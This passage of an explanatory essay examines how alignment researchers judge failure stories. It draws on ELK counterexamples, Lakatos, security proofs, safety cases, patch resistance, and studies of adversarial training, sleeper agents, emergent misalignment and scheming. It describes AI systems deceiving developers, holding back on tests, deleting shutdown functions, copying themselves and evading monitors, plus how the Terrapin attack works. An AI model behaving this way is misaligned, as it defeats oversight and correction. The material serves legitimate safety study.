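The commenter placed Christiano at "worst case", but Christiano sees little difference between that standard and "ordinary paranoia". He expects the best remaining failure story to become less plausible as proposals improve, until it is obviously absurd, and he doesn't think anyone needs to draw a firm line before then. He regards the last standard as a much more distant stopping point.

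A contributor to *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* defends the opposite rule, that a failure doesn't count until someone has demonstrated it, ideally in a deployed product and at least in a toy program. The rule guards against the mistake of taking a danger seriously only because someone has described it vividly. It works well for failures that a tester can stage, but badly for the guarded diamond, where the worrying case is tampering that no person knows how to carry out or detect. ARC argued its counterexamples on paper, so few if any of them would have counted under this rule.

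### Two errors and what they cost

A judge of failure stories can wrongly reject a sound proposal because of a story that could never happen, or pass an unsound one because nobody thought of the story that defeats it. More scrutiny reduces the second error but adds to the first. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of impossible stories. A sound proposal that faces 30 such stories survives them all with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Suppose also that an unsound proposal has a single flaw, and that each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of finding it. All ten miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Both figures assume independent judgements. Reviewers with the same training and reading will tend to miss the same flaw, so the real chance that all ten miss it would be higher.

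While a method exists only on paper, the first error mostly wastes research time, and researchers can reverse it. When Christiano found that his story about simulating every atom was impossible, he could still reconsider imitative generalization. The error does more harm when a story becomes a condition that all later proposals must meet, as in CEGIS and ARC's contest. If one of the contest's nine features can't occur in a real network, ARC may have rejected a method that works. Developers who have no accepted safe method may also go ahead with an unsafe one.

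The harm from the second error depends on what happens after the proposal passes. Christiano would want much more work before anyone used an algorithm where a failure would be catastrophic. That work would include proofs of key properties, tests on inputs chosen to cause trouble, and training runs altered to be as bad as possible without breaking the safety argument's assumptions. Some of these checks could catch flaws that the exercise on paper missed. But an unsound proposal can do damage before anyone deploys it. One critic of Christiano's optimism warned that ideas that are only "in the right neighborhood" could make people feel safer about building more powerful AI, or less inclined to invest in other precautions.

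Christiano's low bar for failure stories therefore makes sense at the stage where he uses it, because a wrong rejection there wastes only a few weeks of work. It couldn't be the rule for deciding whether to deploy a system, because Shah's outline would count against every system ever built.

### Why does a toy model give no guarantee?

Many failure stories take place in a simplified world, such as one where the predictor is a Bayes net. Unlike CEGAR's models, such a world may leave out real behaviour. What follows from a result depends on how the model relates to reality:

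| The simplified model | If the candidate passes | If the candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| includes every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones | it passes in reality | the failure may be spurious |
| includes only real behaviours, but not all of them | it may still fail in reality | it fails in reality |
| omits some real behaviours and adds impossible ones | it may still fail in reality | the failure may be spurious |

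A researcher's toy model usually belongs in the last row. A trained network may store knowledge in a way that no Bayes net captures, so a reporter that is honest in the toy model may deceive in the real world. A Bayes net with a variable for every point in space may also be nothing like what training produces, so a failure in that model may never happen in practice.

Christiano argues in defence that a method meant for the worst case must also work in simple cases. This is correct if the simple case could really occur, which moves the model to the second row, but someone has to judge whether it could. Another reader of his essay worried about the opposite mistake, a solution that works on toy cases but fails in practice. Christiano replied that researchers were still a long way from an algorithm that handles all the toy cases, and that it was an open question how close such an algorithm would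 be to one that really works.

### Three responses to a counterexample

Mathematicians have faced the same problem with much cleaner material. *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, is a dialogue in which a teacher and his pupils discuss polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then the conjecture is

V − E + F = 2.

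A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. To prove that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, the teacher removes one face and stretches the rest flat, so the claim becomes V − E + F = 1. Drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle doesn't change the total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The teacher then takes away the triangles one at a time, in an order that also preserves the total, until one is left, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

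One of the pupils' counterexamples is a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 4. Another is a picture frame with bevelled sides and mitred corners, which has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the same calculation gives 0. Everyone agrees on these counts, but they disagree about what the counterexamples refute.

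One pupil saves the conjecture by redefining a polyhedron as a surface rather than a solid, so that the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Developers would do the same in the guarded diamond case if they defined an honest answer as whatever a careful observer would conclude from the video. The human simulator would then be honest by definition, even though the diamond was gone.

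Redefining a requirement can leave it with no content. *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) recounts a conversation with a researcher who wanted to prove that his operating system leaked no information. Every function satisfied the formula that was supposed to express this, so a proof would have been correct but shown nothing about the system. The researcher was unembarrassed and said that they would have to find another formula. Not every narrow definition is an evasion, however. Christiano limited his goal to egregious misalignment, but he announced the limit before he began looking for failures.

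A more cautious pupil restricts the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. The restricted claim is true, but it excludes many dented solids that satisfy the formula, and it doesn't explain why the picture frame fails. In the vault, the equivalent is to trust the reporter only on questions that people can check. This is much safer, but it excludes the questions people can't check, which are the reason to build a reporter.

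The response that Lakatos finds most fruitful is to go back to the proof and look for the step that fails. The proof assumed that every polyhedron can be stretched flat after it loses a face, but a picture frame can't be, because of the hole through its middle. Stating that assumption as a condition gives a better theorem, which covers the dented solids and excludes the frame because it fails the condition. Another counterexample exposes a second assumption, that a diagonal always splits a face in two. A small cube standing on a face of a larger one gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, because the face it stands on is now a ring, and a cut from the outside of a ring to the inside leaves it in one piece.

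In the ELK work, for example, the story about an enormous predictor exposed the complexity penalty's hidden assumption that translating the predictor's concepts is simpler than simulating a person. Researchers can then ask whether that assumption holds for the networks developers train, which is a better question than whether the story sounds plausible.

Similarly, when every method looks doomed, Christiano may add an assumption about the world and throw out the failure stories that violate it. One commenter asked whether he could also assume that dangerous mispredictions by a trained model are improbable, and support this with simulations and experiments. This comes close to assuming that the system is safe. Stating the assumption lets other people test it, but they still have to decide how much testing is enough.

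### What happened when cryptographers wrote definitions

Christiano's main precedent for his method is cryptography. Its early researchers, he argues, also worked by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and these stories gradually became definitions. Suppose a voter encrypts 0 or 1 with a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. If the scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper can encrypt both numbers herself and see which result matches the vote. Cryptographers rule this out by defining security through a game in which an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them picked by a coin toss, and guesses which it was. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly with probability noticeably above ½, so the voting scheme, where the attacker is always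 right, is insecure.

After that, nobody has to judge whether the story about the eavesdropper is plausible. A proof covers every attacker who plays the game, including those whose method no one has imagined. Proofs also leave less for experts to examine. *In defense of Provable Security* (2013) points out that experts can study the AES cipher closely instead of a hundred ways of using it, because proofs connect the security of several standard methods to that of AES.

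A commenter drew the opposite lesson from the comparison and asked why cryptography hadn't made Christiano much more pessimistic. The case for pessimism is that cryptographers needed decades to refine "security" into the definitions they use now, and that attackers broke all of the earliest deployed public-key algorithms. Alignment concepts are harder to define, and alignment experiments are harder to run.

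Definitions also leave out things that real attackers can do. The attacker in the game above only sees a ciphertext, but a real one may be able to send altered ciphertexts and watch how the system responds. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, gives the example of Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack. He broke an early version of RSA encryption using the error messages from failed attempts. Other attackers measure the power a computer draws while it encrypts, which most security proofs ignore.

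Christiano was not persuaded. In his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a proof doesn't cover, and such gaps remain because people don't care enough about security to close them. He suggested testing this by comparing a security proof for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote servers, with a modern implementation. He guessed that a material weakness in the proof was already known or, if not, that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

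SSH's history since its first security proofs gives both sides some support. In 2002, Bellare and colleagues proved that its encryption was secure. Their model left out the encrypted field that gives each packet's length, and in 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson used that field to break the encryption. Paterson and Watson then published a model that included the field, and later work extended the proofs to newer encryption modes. In 2023, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk broke some of those modes too (*Terrapin Attack*).

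Their attack exploits the way SSH counts packets. Each side keeps a count, and the code that authenticates a packet depends on its number, so if an attacker deletes one packet, the next fails the check. But the counts begin during the opening handshake, before encryption starts, and SSH doesn't reset them afterwards. The attacker slips an extra packet to the client during the handshake, which puts the client's count one ahead of the server's, and then deletes the first encrypted packet from the server. The counts agree again, so every later packet passes the check and neither side detects the loss. This lets an attacker switch off some of SSH's security features.

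Bäumer and colleagues traced the gap to an assumption in the earlier proofs that both counts start at zero when encryption begins. The assumption wasn't apparent from the paper on the newer modes, because it omitted the pseudocode for the encryption schemes. By the time of the attack, the affected modes had been in SSH for about ten years, and 71.6% of the SSH servers on the internet supported at least one of them.

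The length-field weakness fits Christiano's guess, since it had been public for over a decade when he wrote. Terrapin fits less well, because specialists found the flaw by studying the protocol closely, and a layperson who read only the published proof would not have seen the assumption. Neither attack settles his question, because it concerned one particular proof. But the sequence follows the pattern Lakatos described, in which an attack exposes a hidden assumption and the next model includes it explicitly.

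Another reason Christiano was cautious about the comparison is that cryptographers defend a system against adversaries who already exist, while alignment researchers mostly try to avoid creating one. He wasn't sure the two problems behave the same way.

### Answering doubts one at a time

If researchers ever reach a proposal for which they can't think of a failure story, Christiano expects them to start looking for a reason why no such story can exist. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation already write arguments of this kind, called safety cases. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

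Such an argument has steps, so a critic can say which step might be wrong. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a step, and the developers must answer it before they rely on that step. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lets developers gain confidence only by finding and eliminating defeaters. A defeater can cast doubt on the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

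Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent that writes software, and claims that its monitoring program will catch at least 98% of any attempts by the agent to send out confidential files. As evidence, a team of testers made 300 attempts, and the monitor caught them all. By the rule of three, the monitor misses at most 1% of such attempts, with 95% confidence. A reviewer raises three doubts:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Answer | Result |
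|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could use a connection that the monitor doesn't read. | The claim | Engineers block all other connections and test the block. | Eliminated |
| Sixty of the 300 attempts were near copies of others. | The evidence | With 240 distinct attempts the bound is 1.25%, which is still below 2%. | Eliminated |
| The agent may hide files more cleverly than the testers did. | The inference | Developers train a copy of the agent to attack, and repeat the test. | Open, because the copy may hold back on purpose |

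Goodenough and colleagues would write this result as 2|3, meaning two of three defeaters eliminated. They don't treat it as a fraction, and it would be misleading as one, because a company that never thought of the third defeater would report 2|2, which looks better but reflects a less thorough search.

Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want an argument to be indefeasible, meaning that developers have searched for doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. Where possible, each step should be deductive, so that the only uncertainty is whether the premises are true, and reviewers can see those premises. Reviewers can also challenge a defeater, and developers record any doubts they can't remove and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. But the claim that no credible new information would change the decision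 is another claim about all cases, and nobody has a sound checker for it.

Researchers have begun to write safety cases for AI systems in this form. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that a developer uses internally and that might try to steal data. The argument depends on a test in which a red team, a group playing the attacker, builds models that try to steal data. It also needs three further claims, each open to defeaters: that the red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer extrapolates cautiously from the test to real use.

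Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to seriously help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify their confidence in the conclusion, though the attempt improved the argument. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, since a developer can't pursue every doubt equally.

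When the argument is written this way, much of it no longer depends on one person's intuition. A program can check that every recorded doubt has an answer and, if the developers write the steps in formal logic, that the conclusion follows from the premises. Other people can repeat the tests and inspect the blocked connections. A critic with a failure story has to say which step it breaks. Shah's outline, in which a circumstance nobody considered causes a failure, doesn't break any particular step, but it challenges the assumption that the list of doubts is complete.

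No program can confirm that assumption for a system in open-ended use. People also have to judge whether an answer is good enough, whether catching 98% of attempts is acceptable, and whether the top claim covers what they care about. In the example, the company's argument is about keeping files confidential, so it doesn't cover the agent deleting them.

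## Why might repairing known failures not lead to a safe proposal?

Developers who answer every recorded doubt about a system still face the doubts nobody has recorded. Similarly, in every round of CEGIS but the last, the candidate program passes all the tests collected so far but fails on an input that isn't among them. Alignment researchers collect failure stories much as CEGIS collects tests, but how useful those stories are depends on whether the ones that defeated one proposal also apply to the next.

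### Which failure stories apply to later proposals?

In the sign-function sketch, the input 5 is a test for all 243 programs because the specification fixes the same correct output for every program. Some hard situations in alignment work the same way. In the vault example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief takes the diamond and fakes the video. Developers can ask any reporter whether the diamond is still there, and the correct answer is "no" however they trained the reporter. The Alignment Research Center gave a list of such situations to everyone who entered its contest. The list included counterexamples to four earlier proposals, for which the center had retroactively awarded prizes totaling $11,000.

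Other stories depend on a feature of one proposal. When contest entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, the Alignment Research Center replied with the counterexample of a reporter that treats the predictor's internal state as a random number. If a person watching the video would give the diamond a 90% chance of being there, this reporter says "yes" for about 90% of internal states and "no" for the rest. Its answers vary widely but contain no information beyond what is in the video.

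Training favors this reporter only if it rewards variation. Under a penalty on computation time, for example, choosing a random situation would require extra computation and bring no reward. The counterexample may not apply even to similar proposals. One entrant, whose proposal the random reporter had apparently defeated, objected that it didn't fit. That proposal trained a model to predict the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer, then worked backwards to the most likely answer.

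A failure story combines a world with a claim about what a particular training method would produce in it. The world remains a fair test for every later proposal, but the researcher has to work out the claim again for each one. Sometimes this is easy. When someone suggested forcing the predictor to use human concepts, a reader pointed to the existing story in which the best predictor is one that people can't understand. In that world, the restriction would make the method uncompetitive. In other cases, the researcher has to invent a new bad reporter. CEGIS avoids this work because it can run each new program on the stored inputs.

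### Could a few hard cases be enough?

Solar-Lezama's bounded observation hypothesis would hold in alignment only if handling every case on some short list of hard cases guaranteed that a proposal was safe everywhere.

Christiano expects powerful models, however messy, to contain steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence and modelling physics. He also knows of no alignment method that works only because a model is complicated. This gives some reason to hope that a method that fails on simple models would usually fail on messy ones too. If so, we could learn a lot about a method by testing it on a few simple models.

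A long list of failure stories may also describe one underlying problem many times. A commenter on Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an article from a reference site on alignment theory, describes this as a common pattern in theoretical research. A hard problem seems to have many promising approaches, but each has at least one step, and often only one, that doesn't quite work. Researchers usually can't get past this gap until they understand it, but the rest may then be easy.

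A case can rule out many candidates without doing much to show that the survivors are correct. The input 5 eliminates 162 of the 243 sign programs, but 80 of the 81 that pass it are still wrong. Similarly, a few counterexamples defeated most of the entries in ARC's contest, but that may be weak evidence that the remaining entries are safe.

As with the sign function and the blank addition table, whether a few cases are enough depends on how much each one reveals about the others. Arbital uses the term "correlated coverage" for domains where getting some cases right tends to make the others right, and gives mathematics as an example. A system that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture could probably work out Gödel's theorem without special training. The article argues that human values lack this property, because they have many independent parts and getting one right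 doesn't make the others right. Suppose acceptable behaviour depended on 300 independent yes-or-no questions, and each hard case settled a different one. After 50 cases, 2²⁵⁰ different specifications would still fit all of them.

This objection is stronger against the goal of building a system that promotes everything people value than against Christiano's narrower goal of avoiding deception and resistance to correction. Arbital itself suggests looking for parts of alignment that have a simple core and that together make a powerful system safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubts that accepting correction is one of them, since being switched off interferes with almost any goal. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept correction. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replies that this failure is weak evidence, because society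 has put very little effort into the problem.

Any list of hard cases is also limited to the kinds of model its writers have imagined. CEGIS fixes its inputs and its candidate space before it starts, whereas AI developers keep changing how they build models. Yudkowsky expects advanced systems to use concepts entirely unlike human ones. Christiano considers this very uncertain, since models may learn much of how to think by predicting what people write. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, who analyse networks mathematically, still learn something important from each new architecture. This suggests a list based on today's architectures would have gaps.

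Even if a list of failures were enough to lead to a safe proposal, researchers might not recognise that it was enough. Solar-Lezama's programmers didn't have to make that judgment, because they could stop when the checker searched and found no counterexample.

### Why do blocked plans come back in another form?

Repairs may also fail when the system being repaired is itself searching for good plans. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when developers penalize one bad plan, the system may choose the best plan that the penalty doesn't cover. That plan may be almost the same as the one they blocked.

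The article imagines an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of new ways to make people happy, and the programmers forbid them one at a time:

| The system's plan | The programmers' response |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Penalise giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalise the other prohibited drugs |
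| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | Penalise forcing any mind-altering drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Penalise machines that do this |
| Pay people to give others heroin | Penalise giving people such drugs against their will, whoever does it |
| Advertise heroin so that people choose to take it | Penalise persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter people's brains to produce their own opiates | None, because the system can now prevent changes to its goal |

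After the sixth patch, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish. The programmers can't infer from this good behaviour that they have fixed the goal, because the behaviour lasts only until the system becomes capable enough to think of the next plan.

Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern. The system must search for plans that satisfy some criterion, so that a neighbour of the blocked plan can satisfy it too. The range of possible plans must also be too rich for anyone to list the neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can ban the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role, but nobody can do this for every way of affecting a person's brain. Finally, the developers must be unable to say exactly what they want. Chess programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't need an endless list of forbidden positions.

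The broader term "patch resistance" describes problems that tend to reappear somewhere else after a simple fix, though they may still be solvable. One source is the complexity of what people want, as in the happiness example. Another is that some actions are useful for almost any goal. Suppose developers write a shutdown function and the system deletes it because it can achieve more if it stays on. If they penalise the deletion, it writes a program that restarts it after each shutdown. If they then penalise running after a shutdown, it builds a second system to pursue its goals while it is off.

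The ELK work describes a similar theoretical case, in which a human simulator could avoid the penalty for working with many predictors by adding one check.

### What would a better repair look like?

In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano agrees that designs that maximise a stated goal with a list of exceptions look doomed. He concludes that developers should abandon such designs instead of patching them. If they can't define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximise any explicit definition. He had worked on systems that choose actions a person would approve of. Yudkowsky answered that, once someone specified them fully, these systems would probably also search a rich space of plans for the highest score.

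The Arbital article on patch resistance describes how, in the history of AI, a new kind of model replaced a growing list of patches. Early researchers tried to write logical rules for a burglar alarm that an earthquake could also set off. The rule "If the alarm rings, there is a burglar" needed an exception for earthquakes, and similar problems needed their own exceptions. A causal model needs no hand-written exceptions because it represents what causes the alarm, and the chance of a burglar can be calculated from that. Suppose burglars come on 1 day in 1,000 and earthquakes, independently, on 1 day in 10,000, and that either always sets off the alarm but nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglar is about 91%. If there was an earthquake that day, the chance falls back to 0.1%.

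A repair that addresses the cause of a failure should therefore also prevent related failures that its designers didn't use to develop it. In the shutdown example, developers could base the repair only on the deleted function and save the restart program and the second system as tests. If the repair removed the system's reason to stay on, neither should appear. They should repeat the test after giving the system more options and more capability, since that is when the old problem would return. It would also help to check which plans the system ranked just below the one it chose. If jokes score 20 and a harmful plan would score 99 once it became available, the repair has done little about the cause.

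Arbital suggests letting the system use only the kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of everything they haven't forbidden. Plans that nobody considered are then blocked by default rather than allowed, including good ones. The approved kinds still have to be narrow enough to contain no harmful plans.

None of these arguments shows that every repair will fail. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that Yudkowsky often attacks one way of carrying out an idea and becomes pessimistic about the whole idea. Future researchers can choose the details, so refuting one version doesn't refute the claim that some version works, just as one failed program doesn't show that a sketch has no solution.

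An incomplete repair can also be useful for a while. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah said that many methods leave the problem unsolved but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. His example was a system that describes plans without carrying them out, which could cause a catastrophe only through a plan so complicated that the people executing it didn't notice where it led. Shah thought such measures had a real chance of lasting until AI could help remove the danger. Yudkowsky thought that any plan powerful enough to remove it would be too complicated for people to check, and that a system restricted to weaker plans would be no help in removing it.

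### What if the first serious failure is the last?

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that developers cannot rely on this loop for a system capable enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to propose another candidate after the system failed. Developers therefore have to train and test weaker systems and rely on the results carrying over to stronger ones.

Some failures may not occur in weaker systems. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If about half of alignment problems first appear after this one, developers will face them when they can no longer trust the behaviour they observe. A system might also consider overpowering its developers only once it could succeed. Researchers could try to produce these problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form and find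 solutions that still worked on the real versions. Yudkowsky expects training against an imitation takeover in a toy setting to produce local patches that a much more capable system would break. He thinks people could solve alignment if they had a century of unlimited retries.

Christiano agrees that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from earlier failures. They can already study toy versions of misalignment and try to explain how existing models work. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capability gradually increases, so a safety method would have to carry over from each stage to a slightly more capable one rather than across a single large jump.

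He thinks researchers can study deceptive good behaviour in advance too. If they fail to solve it, the result is a catastrophe whatever other problems it was hiding. If they solve it, they can observe the other problems and work on them. If they have a 60% chance of solving deception and then a 50% chance of solving everything else, their overall chance is 30%, whether or not deception hid the other problems at first.

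This calculation assumes that the remaining problems then appear in a form people can survive, with enough time left to solve them. Yudkowsky's example of a takeover directly challenges this assumption. One critic of his argument suggests testing for takeover attempts in a simulated world with planted loopholes, such as a software weakness that real developers have already fixed. A system that tried to exploit the weakness would expose itself without causing harm. The test would miss a system that recognised the simulation or preferred to wait.

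The dispute is largely about whether each fatal failure has an earlier, harmless version similar enough for the same repair to work. Christiano is more optimistic about this scientific question, but he is much less confident that companies will act on early failures, because they can build valuable products without solving alignment and nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late.

### Can researchers estimate a failure rate without seeing a failure?

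ARC's present approach would avoid the need for an early version of the failure. According to a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, it hopes to do the following:

1. Watch training and record structure as the network acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve a program that estimates the network's behaviour from its trained weights.
3. Combine the program with a description of the inputs the network will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
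4. Train the network to reduce that estimate.

Someone who understands a network's internals could estimate how often it fails without having an example of a failure. Suppose a network fails catastrophically only when 20 internal switches are all on, and each switch is independently on for half of all inputs. The probability of failure is then 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A thousand random tests would almost certainly find no failure, but someone who understood the switches could calculate the failure rate and train the network to lower it.

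ARC calls this kind of estimate "mechanistic". It has no precise definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. The researcher illustrates the rule by asking for the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

Suppose someone scores 1,000 of these numbers and the scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling treats the rest as similar and gives an average of 40/1,000 = 0.04. The mechanistic method starts from the assumption that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's, so the best guess for every unexamined number is zero and the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the assumption is right, sampling 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about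 0.03, roughly a thousand times larger than the mechanistic method's. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance in the long run but not that they are independent, so the mechanistic estimate is an informed guess and could be badly wrong.

ARC's goal for neural networks is the Matching Sampling Principle. In its average-case form, the principle is that for every architecture and level of precision, there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. The algorithm estimates their average output on inputs drawn from a bell curve more efficiently than sampling does. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, variance and similar statistics for each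 layer from those of the layer before.

For a single neuron whose input z comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a short calculation gives the average of max(0, z) as 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 1%, would take about 21,000 inputs.

The result covers networks with random weights, but training makes weights far from random. In the example with 20 switches, training might make all of them respond to the same feature of the input. They would then be on together half the time, and the estimate of one in a million would be too low by a factor of more than 500,000. ARC's guiding idea is that any such surprise has a structural reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. It suspects the advice should be short programs that could have produced the network. For AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself,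 the advice could in principle consist of the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this kind, and the researcher says continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

Training against the estimate also recreates the nearest unblocked strategy problem, because a network can lower the estimate either by becoming safer or by failing in a way the estimator misses. Yudkowsky raises the same objection to training against any detector of dangerous thoughts. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that remains accurate when networks are trained against it, which is why ARC wants to follow the network's structure from the start.

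Real inputs are harder to describe than inputs drawn from a bell curve. Analyzing a network can't reveal how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so ARC accepts sampling as a way to learn about the inputs. The researcher argues that training may have shaped the network to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. This argument is less reassuring for inputs from people trying to make the system fail. ARC has spent little time on the problem, but it now sees a series of definite technical questions where it previously had no approach.

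It has recently spent very little time on what the network should be aligned to, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the plan. The estimator needs a mathematical function that scores the network's outputs or their effects on the world. To count a theft from the vault as a failure, that function would have to distinguish a world in which the diamond is safe from one in which people only believe it is.

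## Does retraining on found failures prevent failures that were not found?

ARC's estimator is still a research goal. For now, developers repair language models by searching for failures and training them on those they find. This training makes good behaviour on the failed cases more likely but, unlike a stored test in CEGIS, doesn't guarantee that the next model handles them. Only experiments can show whether the model also improves on cases that nobody found.

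### Three rounds of attack on a story filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, ran this loop on a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's attempt to build a system that continues a story without injuring any of the characters. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and the system discarded sentences that scored too high. The researchers looked for failures in which the classifier let an injury through.

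Researchers trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked and retrained it three times. Human labellers checked whether each new passage contained an injury.

| Round | Searcher | Passages added to training | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors working by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3, paraphrasing the contractors' passages | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors with a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

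The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors using it took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, they took an average of 20 and 44 minutes, respectively.

Retraining helped against some attacks outside the training set. Training on the first two rounds alone made the third kind of attack take longer. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that training had missed. In Arbital's examples of patch resistance, by contrast, blocking one bad plan leads the system to another.

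After retraining, contractors could still find a failure every 26 minutes. At that rate, 100 people working eight hours would find about 1,850 a day. Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a fresh sample of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. The sample was too small to show even a halving of the true miss rate. Ziegler and colleagues called the work exploratory and asked for better ways to measure very rare failures. They attributed much of the system's reliability to a strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless passages but did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories.

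Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* gives examples of injuries the classifier still missed. In one, a man sits in his fireplace and lets the flames lap at his flesh, and the classifier puts the chance of injury at 0.1%. Redwood's researchers suggested that they may have run too few rounds and that the model may have been too weak to understand some passages. They had also asked contractors for the lowest possible scores, which encouraged borderline injuries over obvious ones.

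The failures found also depended on who was searching. Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier themselves, using different tactics from the contractors, and found passages with direct injuries. The contractors' later finds were mostly ambiguous, and on their own could have suggested that only minor failures remained.

### Failures that depend on a trigger

Redwood's attackers could try any passage and see its score at once. A failure is much harder to find if it appears only in response to a signal that the testers don't know. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to fail in this way and called them sleeper agents. The models behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared, and then pursued a harmful goal.

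According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that describes the experiment, the behaviour could survive standard safety training. This included adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour from tests without removing it.

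Suppose a model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase, and sometimes when it contains a similar one. Testers find only the similar phrases and train the model to behave well on them. A model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves only on the exact phrase would both pass all their tests, so they would receive identical feedback, as the direct translator and the human simulator did in the vault example.

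Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often such triggers arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer to ordinary development. It starts from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Its researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair the model by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. On the standard test questions, misaligned answers fell to nearly zero. But when the instructions at the start of the prompt resembled those of a coding task, the model still gave a substantial share of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The researchers had not chosen this trigger, which came from the context of the original bad training.

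*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In most of its experiments, realignment training reduced emergent misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it. This is good evidence that a repair can carry over between tasks. However, the repaired GPT-4o's misalignment score was also nearly zero, then rose when the researchers recreated the context of its earlier training, so developers should test that context before concluding that a repair is complete.

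### What if the model recognises the test?

Tests can also mislead when the model notices that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The study looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

As a repair, the researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules prohibit covert actions and strategic deception. They also require the model to report violations and, if it cannot comply, to refuse the task and alert people. The researchers then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The people who built these had not built the training environments, and they used different methods and aimed at different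 uses.

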